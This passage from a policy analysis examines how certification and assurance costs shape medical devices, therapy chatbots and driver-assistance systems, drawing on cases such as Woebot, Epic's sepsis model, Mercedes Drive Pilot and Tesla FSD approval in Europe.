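Official sources agree that there is a problem but give less detail about its size. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains in *Medical devices simplifying the rules* that the European Commission's evaluation found the rules had led to unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The Commission proposed simpler rules in December 2025. It has also funded its own surveys of manufacturers, but these share some of the weaknesses of the industry's surveys. Cernescu and Loh (2025) report in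 *The EU Commission Publishes Second Survey Results on Medical Device Availability* that the second survey had 254 validated respondents and an unknown response rate.

Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) reports that notified bodies had issued 11,292 certificates under the new rules for devices and diagnostic tests by the end of 2024. More than 500,000 devices had certificates under the old rules, but the difference between the two numbers is not the number of devices that left the market, because one certificate can cover many devices.

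Azamatov and colleagues found no public data that track the availability of individual devices and link it to certification records. Better evidence should come from the EU's device database, where registration became compulsory in May 2026. From January 2028, notified bodies must also publish the median time and cost of their assessments, providing figures that do not depend on manufacturers' reports.

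The effect on patients is just as hard to measure. MedTech Europe (2026), citing the Commission's evaluation, notes that reports of serious incidents rose by 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%, and argues that more reporting does not automatically make products safer. Neither figure measures how many injuries the stricter rules prevented or how many patients went without a device because its maker withdrew it. A hospital can easily replace a discontinued bandage but may have no substitute for a device that only one company made for a rare condition.

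Azamatov and colleagues cite surveys in which some manufacturers report responding by shifting first approvals and launches away from the EU. In 2010, by contrast, Makower's respondents said their devices reached American patients an average of two years later than patients abroad.

Other firms may leave the certified market altogether. *Do Regulatory Changes Seriously Affect the Medical Devices Industry?*, a study of the Czech Republic, warns that some small and medium-sized firms may switch from medical devices to other products and take their skills with them. A maker of physical devices may need a new product to leave the market, but a software company can sometimes leave by changing the purpose it claims for its existing product.

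## Health software sold outside device regulation

A company that sells a breathing app in the United States can change whether the app counts as a medical device by rewriting its advertising, because the law defines a device largely by its intended use. In 2016 Congress excluded from that definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease.

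### One app with four claims

The table shows how the FDA would probably treat an app that teaches relaxation exercises and suggests one each day, under four different descriptions of the app. The third row follows *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation by an agency official. The other rows follow examples in *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's policy on low-risk products.

| What the maker claims | Probable treatment |
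|---|---|
| The app helps you manage stress | Not a device |
| The app teaches relaxation skills that, with a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with anxiety | Wellness product, which the FDA does not intend to review |
| The app gives patients diagnosed with anxiety a daily coping technique | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| The app helps treat an anxiety disorder | Device, normally reviewed before sale |

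Only the last claim is expensive to make, because existing rules for therapy software require software validation, hazard analysis and well-controlled clinical trials, as agency staff explained in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The same claim can also bring in money, since Medicare payment rules for 2025 cover computerised behavioural therapy devices that the FDA has authorised, according to Guerrieri. A company that sells directly to consumers gives up much less by choosing a milder claim.

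A wellness product must also be low risk. The FDA asks whether it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could be dangerous without specific controls. These questions fit chatbots poorly because a chatbot can do harm through what it says, for example to a suicidal user. The agency also suggests considering whether it already regulates products of the same type, which might count against a chatbot that delivers a recognised behavioural therapy.

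Zuckerman, in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, objected to the regulatory boundary between wellness and illness. Someone who uses an app for poor coping skills can deteriorate unpredictably and need professional help, so they may move from wellness to illness while the app's claim stays the same.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients.

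The wellness revision mainly helped makers of wearables. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy now expressly covers non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose. The maker may offer the readings only for wellness, and may not present the product as a substitute for an authorised device or use it to prompt specific medical action. Values that resemble clinical measurements need validation, but the maker can validate them through its own testing, so no outsider has to accept the evidence.

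In the FDA's current examples, a wristband that estimates blood pressure with an optical sensor, to help users assess their recovery from exercise, qualifies as a wellness product if its maker has validated the values. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not qualify, even if its maker warns diabetics against using it, because the needles pierce the skin.

The decision-support guidance interprets a separate exclusion, which has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as patient records. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also support a professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

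The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate", leaving developers to decide. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the FDA has otherwise kept its overall approach to single recommendations.

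Therapy chatbots gained little from either revision. A product that claims to treat an anxiety disorder still falls outside the wellness policy, and the decision-support exclusion does not cover software for patients. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page on a mental health app's website, notes that neither document mentions AI.

### Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Epic's sepsis prediction model is one of the few widely used, uncleared health products whose performance researchers have measured. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, included the model in its software without FDA clearance, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

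Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 on this measure and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of admissions but caught only a third of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

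Prenosis sought FDA authorisation for its Sepsis ImmunoScore and received it through a De Novo request in April 2024. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 0.81 at hospitals whose data had not been used to develop the tool.

The Michigan researchers tested Epic's model on general hospital admissions, while Prenosis's tool is for patients whom doctors already suspect of having an infection. The Michigan study was also independent, whereas Prenosis helped produce its own results. The gap between 0.63 and 0.81 therefore does not measure what FDA review achieves. The difference between Epic's figures and Michigan's is more informative, because it shows how far a maker's claims can exceed performance in a new setting when buyers have no independent test to consult.

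An uncleared tool can also perform well. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins, which lacked FDA clearance at the time. Mortality was about 19% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose clinicians confirmed its alert within three hours than among those whose clinicians did not. The study did not randomize clinicians' responses, so some of that difference may reflect which patients got prompt attention.

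The FDA's 2022 guidance classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device, but Epic's model was already in wide use. It came with a record system that hospitals had already bought, which gave them a reason to adopt it even if a cleared alternative might have been better. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, after the results of independent testing became public. Hospitals can at least test such a model on their own records, which someone choosing a therapy app at home cannot do.

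### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was a therapy chatbot that used prewritten scripts to guide users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In a small 2017 trial by Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, depression symptoms fell more among young adults who used it for two weeks than among those given an e-book. Darcy founded Woebot, so the trial was not independent.

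The company retired the app on June 30, 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Meeting them had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI, which the agency had given no guidance on testing. A team of nine stayed to build a new product that would avoid FDA regulation. According to the summary of STAT's fuller article, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy believes AI is moving faster than the FDA can regulate it.

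The cost of authorising a treatment doesn't by itself explain why Woebot closed its consumer app, which it could already offer without FDA authorisation. DiMe's *Woebot Case Study* includes the company's statement that the FDA had not evaluated, cleared or approved its apps for adults, adolescents and maternal health. Woebot had separately developed a treatment for postpartum depression, which received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2021, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That designation offers faster review but does not permit sale.

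Weak revenue probably explains part of it. If the consumer app could not cover its costs, the company needed customers such as insurers, who might have paid more for an authorised treatment. But authorisation did not guarantee income. Pear Therapeutics had FDA authorisation for apps that treated addiction and insomnia, and still filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay. In the choice model, such a company faces a large *K* without the higher margin meant to justify it.

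Language models also made a scripted chatbot look dated. Three weeks after Woebot closed, Slingshot AI launched Ash, a therapy chatbot built on its own language model. Aguilar (2025) reported in *DeepMind plugs an NIH funding hole & a16z-backed AI therapy goes live* that the company had raised more than $50 million in additional funding. Investors were therefore still willing to back AI therapy that a company could sell without waiting for the FDA.

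Kintsugi is a clearer example of a company worn down by assurance costs. It developed AI that screened for depression and anxiety from the sound of a person's voice. Its chief executive told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that a De Novo request was coming, but by February 2026 the company had shut down. Kintsugi said it had spent $30 million in total. According to Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), $16 million of that went to regulatory work over four years, and the company never filed. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, so it has an interest in such warnings. Kintsugi also cited a distressed market as a reason for closing. It then released its models for anyone to download, without the review it had sought.

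Some closures had causes other than regulation. Joe Braidwood shut down the therapy platform Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems (Lazzaro, 2025, *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*).

### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression who are not in therapy.

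The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members wanted trials to enrol people like those who would use the device, count missed warning signs and adverse events, and measure outcomes suited to the condition. Members thought that comparing the chatbot with a waiting list might not be ideal. For versions that diagnose and treat without a clinician, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. They also wanted monitoring after sale to mirror the evidence gathered before sale.

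Mintz's *FDA Flux November 2025 Newsletter* (2025) said that such requirements would reduce risks to patients but substantially raise development costs. Updates to the underlying model could add to those costs, although the FDA lets makers of AI devices agree on some updates with the agency in advance.

A year later, in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* confirmed that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. The FDA told MedTech Dive that it had not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose.

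The FDA is still working out what evidence to ask for. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that proposed assessing generative AI devices partly by their competence, much as doctors take exams and then work under supervision. It also raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported hundreds of comments in response.

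The agency has let one such service reach patients through a pilot programme that exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data. Limbic's AI voice agent will deliver therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with anxiety or depression. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, each session lasts 20 minutes and clinicians oversee the service.

### Ash and the general-purpose chatbots

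Illinois enacted a law restricting AI therapy in August 2025. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* quotes the central provision, which bars companies from offering or advertising therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law exempts wellness products such as meditation apps, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025).

Slingshot, which had marketed Ash as the first AI designed for therapy, responded by blocking users in Illinois. According to Fortune (2025), Slingshot told them that "misguided legislation" banned products like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots alone. Slingshot had an obvious interest in making that complaint, but it was right that people in Illinois could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as therapy.

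Another app, Earkick, instead changed its chatbot's description from an AI counsellor to a "chatbot for self care". Slingshot made a similar distinction at the FDA's November meeting. Its representative presented Ash as a wellness product for stress and relationship problems and asked the committee not to recommend overly prescriptive rules.

Estimates of how many people use general-purpose chatbots for mental health depend heavily on whom researchers ask. A widely quoted figure of 48.7% comes from *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 499 American adults who had used a language model and reported an ongoing mental health condition. This group was especially likely to seek this kind of help, so the figure should not be applied to all adults or all chatbot users.

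Rates are lower in broader groups. A study cited by MedTech Dive found that nearly a quarter of language-model users had used one for mental health. GAO reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, which implies millions of young people.

### Evidence of benefit and harm

The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Its developers first trained models on online peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but the responses were unsafe or ineffective, so they switched to conversations written by experts. In a trial of 210 adults, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave half of them access to Therabot and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, Therabot users' depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% and their anxiety symptoms by 31%. Xi (2026), in *Artificial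 intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, confirms that these users improved more than people on the waiting list.

A waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing, so some of Therabot's apparent benefit may come from attention or hope. The comparison does resemble the choice facing someone who can't get a therapist, but it doesn't show whether Therabot works better than ChatGPT. The result also can't be generalized to other chatbots, because staff monitored the conversations and few consumer products have been prepared as carefully.

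Researchers have mostly measured unsafe answers from general-purpose models rather than harm. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study by Rachel Draelos and colleagues in which 16 physicians assessed four models' answers to 222 medical questions. They rated 5% of Claude's answers (about 11) and 13.5% of GPT-4o's (about 30) unsafe. The questions covered general medicine, not therapy, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. An unsafe answer does no harm if the user ignores it or checks with a doctor.

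GAO notes that general-purpose chatbots have been linked to people harming themselves, and that some developers have since added safeguards. These cases don't show how often chatbots cause harm, because nobody knows how many similar conversations ended well or what would have happened without the chatbot. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Alexander Diel and colleagues found 119 papers on the mental health harms of these chatbots and catalogued 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that the frequency and effects of problems such as hallucination and flattery remain unclear.

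The FDA does not intend to check whether products covered by its wellness policy comply with the rules that require device makers to report deaths and serious injuries. General-purpose chatbots make no medical claim, so they also fall outside that reporting system. An analyst trying to calculate total harm would therefore have no reliable figure for the risk of uncertified alternatives to regulated devices.

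### Displacement or a better product

There is fairly good evidence that assurance costs influence developers. Woebot's remaining team chose a product outside the FDA's reach, and Kintsugi ran out of money before it could file. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because nobody wanted to be the first to test the agency's requirements. This resembles the delay Stern found among pioneers of high-risk devices, but some health software companies can avoid it by claiming less about what their products do.

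The evidence that assurance costs led users to switch products is much weaker. No generative chatbot had been authorised, so people could not have left one for ChatGPT. Woebot's consumer apps were not authorised either, so anyone who switched from them to a language model was already using an unauthorised product. General-purpose chatbots are free or already paid for, available at any hour and useful for many other things. They would probably have attracted most of these users even if FDA review had cost nothing.

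Slow approval may still have limited users' choices. With clearer requirements, a few tested chatbots might have been on sale by 2026, and some people might have preferred one that a doctor could prescribe and an insurer would pay for. The number of such people is unknown, and Pear's bankruptcy is a reason not to assume it would have been large.

Ash's withdrawal from Illinois shows more directly how a rule can shift use, although the rule restricted who may provide therapy rather than requiring evidence that Ash could have paid to produce. Its former users there could switch to a general-purpose chatbot, see a human therapist or go without. Whether the law made them safer depends on how many did each, and on whether Ash was safer than the chatbots that remained.

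## The choice between driver assistance and automated driving

Carmakers, much like makers of wellness apps, can choose how their product is classified. A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes in city traffic is Level 2 if its maker tells the driver to supervise, and Level 3 or 4 if the maker says the driver may look away. SAE International, whose scale regulators use, lets the manufacturer assign the level according to what it designed the system to do. Carmakers can therefore face very different demands for proof for two cars that drive equally well.

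### What a supervising driver saves the maker

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. The car and driver together then crash once every 10 million miles. To let the driver look away without raising the crash rate, the maker needs a car that makes a dangerous mistake only once every 10 million miles. The failure-free test distance needed to demonstrate the car's mistake rate then rises from 30,000 miles to 30 million.

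These numbers are invented, and the assumption about the driver is the weakest. After months of smooth driving, a driver who has stopped paying attention might miss one mistake in ten, and the system and driver together would crash once every 100,000 miles. No American rule requires manufacturers to measure how often drivers miss mistakes. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reported that a congressman had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The footage shows that some drivers can fall asleep while the car is moving, but not how common this is.

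Level 3 also needs more hardware. If the brakes or the power supply fail while the driver is reading, the car has to stay under control until the driver takes over. According to WardsAuto, turning the newest Mercedes Level 2 system into a Level 3 system would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. The maker would have to pay most of this cost to make the car safe, even if nobody asked for evidence.

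Liability also affects the choice. At Level 2 the driver remains legally responsible, while at Level 3 the maker can expect much of the blame for a crash that happens while the system is driving. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman. Federal investigators said the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). Makers of Level 2 systems will often have a defence of this kind, because the driver is always in charge.

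Keeping a system at Level 2 doesn't always protect the manufacturer from liability. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older Level 2 system, and awarded about $243 million against the company. Level 2 reduces *L* in the choice model, but a large company can still owe large damages.

A Level 4 vehicle does not automatically need federal approval in the United States. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, after self-certifying that the vehicle met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, partly to examine whether the certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. States impose most of the approval burden at Levels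 3 and 4. California, for example, requires companies to get permits before they can offer driverless rides.

### Why Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system in American cars, in late 2023. In January 2026 it left the system out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon, and instead promoted MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it calls "Level 2++". The new system can drive through cities and change lanes in heavy traffic, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

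Drive Pilot did much less. It worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Customers had to order the required hardware and then pay $2,500 a year.

Press accounts give several reasons for the decision, and only some of them are assurance costs.

| Reason | What happened | Is it an assurance cost? |
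|---|---|---|
| State-by-state approval | Drive Pilot worked in only two states | Yes |
| Narrow operating limits | 40 mph in the US, 95 km/h in Germany | Partly |
| Expensive hardware | Level 3 needs redundant steering, braking and power | Mostly a cost of safety itself |
| Failed supplier | Mercedes ended its lidar contract with Luminar | No |
| Weak demand | Few buyers would pay for such limited abilities | Only as far as approval caused the limits |

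According to WardsAuto, Mercedes cited the difficulty of state-by-state certification as a reason for dropping Drive Pilot in the United States. But it also dropped the system in Germany, which requires only a single national approval. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* attributes the German decision to weak demand, because few customers would pay several thousand euros extra for a system that worked only up to 95 km/h and could hand control back to the driver within seconds.

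International rules have allowed systems like Drive Pilot to reach 130 km/h since 2023, so the German speed limit for Drive Pilot did not come directly from them. Mercedes had presumably engineered and demonstrated the system only up to 95 km/h. A higher speed would have required longer-range sensors and more evidence, and no public figures separate the two costs.

The sensor explanation is also uncertain. Drive Pilot used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Dnistran reports that Mercedes ended its deal with Luminar in 2024 because the supplier had not met its contract. He lists only cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors for the replacement, while WardsAuto reports that it also has lidar.

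In Europe, Mercedes gave up a system it could sell for one it couldn't yet sell. According to heise, the Level 2++ system was at first approved only in China, and European customers would have to wait for the law to allow it. That choice would be odd if Mercedes had mainly wanted to escape approval.

The small market probably mattered most. Even a hypothetical 2,000 American subscribers would have brought in only $5 million a year to cover redundant hardware, engineering and approvals. Assurance costs contributed by keeping the U.S. market small, but the case doesn't show that cheaper approval alone would have saved Drive Pilot. Mercedes says it is now working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which more people might want to buy.

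### How one letter stopped the comma one

In September 2016, George Hotz's start-up comma.ai announced the comma one, a $999 device that would take over steering and speed control in certain Hondas. A month later, NHTSA sent the company a letter in which it "strongly encouraged" delaying sales until the company could ensure the device was safe. Quartz's *Self-driving car startup cancels first product* reports that the agency asked how owners would install the device, when sales would begin and how it fitted the rules on rear-view mirrors. Hotz cancelled the device, complaining that the agency hadn't attempted a dialogue and that dealing with regulators and lawyers wasn't worth it.

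Hotz had argued that the product was only a better version of the lane keeping and adaptive cruise control that Honda already sold in the same cars. No law required comma.ai to get approval first, and the questions in the letter look cheap to answer. But *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017) reports that NHTSA threatened daily fines if the company put untested technology on the road, at a time when comma.ai had 12 people and was funded by $3.1 million of seed money. In the choice model, the letter raised *L* much more than *K*.

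In November 2016 the company released its driving software, openpilot, for free, along with plans for a device to run it, so owners could build and install the system themselves. Some AI models are also released this way. Hotz said that 73 drivers were using openpilot by August 2017. The letter had stopped the commercial product but not the technology, though far fewer people used it in that first year than might have bought a finished device.

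The company later resumed selling hardware. Its current device, the comma four, went on sale in November 2025 for $999, the same price as the cancelled product. The buyer installs openpilot during setup, and the software works with more than 300 car models. Openpilot remains a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it.

There is no good public estimate of openpilot's crash rate, so nobody can say whether NHTSA's letter prevented injuries. The letter may have led the company to improve driver monitoring, or it may only have shifted installation and some of the legal risk to customers.

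### Tesla's two routes to drivers

Tesla began sending its Full Self-Driving software to selected American customers in October 2020, and by November 2022 any North American owner who had paid for it could use it. Despite the name, it was a Level 2 system, and no federal authority had to approve it. Tesla could also release new versions without anyone's approval.

In Europe the same kind of product needed approval even though the driver was still in charge. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of testing by the agency, on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. Tesla's work included more than 13,000 rides with customers, 4,500 track scenarios and documents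 covering over 400 requirements, according to Electrek (2026).

Level 2 systems can be deployed without certification in the United States but require it in Europe. RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software differ and should not be treated as equivalent.

The Dutch approval relied partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, which lets one country provisionally approve technology that existing rules don't cover. Other countries can recognise that approval, and *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that twelve had approved the system by late November. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if the EU as a whole authorises the system, the Commission must then propose changes to the UN rules on driver assistance. Tesla would then have paid to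 settle requirements that its competitors can use, as pioneers of new medical devices do.

Regulators' objections have changed the product. The software used to let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported on November 3 that RDW had approved a reduction to 10%. Tesla also tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. American drivers had been using the system for years by the time European governments won these changes.

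The EU vote may come on December 15, 2026. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported on December 4 that France, long sceptical, would vote in favour. Germany's transport minister had backed approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026).

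That may still not be enough. Faisal puts the twelve approving countries at 28.7% of the population. Germany would add about 19% and France about 15%, bringing the total to 14 countries and about 62 or 63% of the population, so Tesla would need at least one more medium-sized country. A rejection would cancel the national approvals, and the committee could also postpone the vote again.

The European process also has weaknesses. Popa reported that Tesla had asked to keep the safety file sealed, so outside researchers can't check it. The European Transport Safety Council cites a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. RDW replies that its own experts checked how Tesla had collected the data and reviewed the statistics independently. RDW seems to have become more cautious. When it explained the April approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance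 systems, but in its June statement it said "at least as safe".

### What the crash records can support

Driverless taxis have much better crash evidence than supervised systems do. The table shows what each of the main sources measured.

| System | Exposure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 56.7 million miles | Human drivers in the same cities | 85% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
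| Waymo, driverless | 25.3 million miles | Insured drivers of recent car models | 90% fewer bodily injury claims |
| BMW and Nissan, Level 2 | Insurance claims and police-reported crashes | Similar cars without Level 2 | No convincing safety benefit |
| Tesla, Level 2, Netherlands | About 24 million km (15 million miles) | None published for this period | No "relevant incidents" |
| Tesla, Level 2, US investigation | 2.88 million cars, mileage not given | None | 58 reports, 14 crashes, 23 people injured |

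The first result comes from Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who adjusted the human benchmark for the streets where Waymo's taxis drive and for injuries that people never report to the police. The average human driver is still a fairly easy benchmark to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with recent car models that had modern safety equipment, and Waymo's advantage hardly shrank. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for average human drivers over the same distance.

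Waymo employees worked on both studies, and the company chose the cities and could keep its cars off the road in difficult conditions. The evidence on injuries is still strong. Evidence on deaths is more limited, because 56.7 million miles is well short of the 275 million needed to show even parity with human drivers.

Crash counts also leave out other harms. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may never appear in them. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power cuts.

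The best comparison for Level 2 is between similar cars with and without the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that BMW and Nissan cars with partial automation showed no convincing reduction in crashes beyond what features such as automatic emergency braking achieve. ETSC makes the same point about assisted driving in general in a letter to European ministers. The Institute's results concern simpler systems than Tesla's and count all cars fitted with the technology, whether or not the driver had switched it on.

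The Dutch figures are weak evidence about serious crashes. At the American rates used in *Driving to Safety*, ordinary drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths and 11 or 12 injuries over 15 million miles, so we would expect no deaths over that distance anyway. Seeing no injuries would be mildly encouraging, but RDW does not define a "relevant incident", and its mileage figure covers all driving by equipped cars, which may include driving with the system off.

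American figures have the opposite problem. A Xinhua report carried by Sina (2026) describes an investigation NHTSA opened in October 2025 into Teslas that had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) counts nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. These cases can reveal a dangerous fault, but they can't show whether the system crashes more often than human drivers, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far it drove, on which roads, or how often a driver stepped in.

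The reporting rules add to the difficulty. NHTSA requires driverless fleets to report fairly minor crashes, but Level 2 makers only the more serious ones, such as those in which an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital. A car that sends crash data to its maker will also produce more reports than one that doesn't, even if both crash equally often. Tesla's own comparisons have not settled the matter. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) says that Reuters found the evidence weaker than the company claims.

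Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress in January 2026 that Level 2 vehicles had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. That is surely true, but Brooks (2026) gave no rates. There are millions of Level 2 cars and only thousands of driverless taxis. The total still matters for public health, because a modest risk across millions of cars can kill more people than a larger risk in a small fleet.

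Nobody has shown that driving systems with lighter assurance are less safe. Waymo's record is the best available, and its cars had no federal approval for their driving either, though California required permits and the company had strong reason to fear a serious crash. To isolate the effect of assurance, a researcher would need to compare similar Level 2 systems under strict and light rules, using the miles driven on each. Tesla's American and European fleets could allow something close to this comparison in a few years if the company released the data, although the roads and the software differ.

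### New rules built on safety cases

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, present a safety case, and monitor and report on its vehicles in use. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the rules were due to take effect about a month after adoption.

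The draft rules contain no numerical target. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the maker must argue that its system is free of "unreasonable risk", using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities can inspect the simulation tools and demand more tests. The lack of a fixed threshold leaves room for new designs, but the first applicants will have to find out how much evidence is enough.

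In Europe, the safety case becomes part of type approval. In the United States, the UN text has no automatic effect, and Sidley's lawyers think the country almost certainly won't copy it into law.

Congress has been considering a weaker version, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a safety case for Level 3 and above. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that manufacturers could certify the safety case themselves. One legal analysis of the January draft said that companies would file it with NHTSA, while Brooks said that the draft would let them keep it unless the government asked for it. Brooks called it a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Either way, the car would still reach users without outside certification.

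The bill would also stop states from regulating a vehicle's automated driving once it has a safety case. A related bill would let a maker exempt up to 90,000 vehicles from federal standards, instead of the current 2,500.

Neither the safety-case requirement for cars nor the limit on state rules appears close to becoming law. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after its Democratic co-sponsor had withdrawn. In June, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the responsible committee had still not reached bipartisan agreement, although its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large transport package. That package already contained a safety-case rule for driverless lorries, requiring them to perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. The package was still in dispute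 on November 18, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration is working on federal requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

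On paper, the UN rules and the SELF DRIVE Act widen the gap between Levels 2 and 3, because they require a safety case only from Level 3 upwards. Brooks objects to this and calls it the "Level 2 Loophole". A maker with a borderline product would have one more reason to tell the driver to keep watching, because doing so would avoid the need for a safety case.

The gap could narrow for some companies. The UN rules cover city streets as well as motorways, and a maker could reuse much of one safety case in several countries, spreading the fixed cost over more cars. In the United States, a self-certified safety case might cost Mercedes less than seeking permission state by state. Brooks warns that the bill's wording might also block some claims under state law, which would reduce the maker's liability. Level 3 would then be more attractive to makers even if the cars were no safer, because injured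 people would have less recourse.

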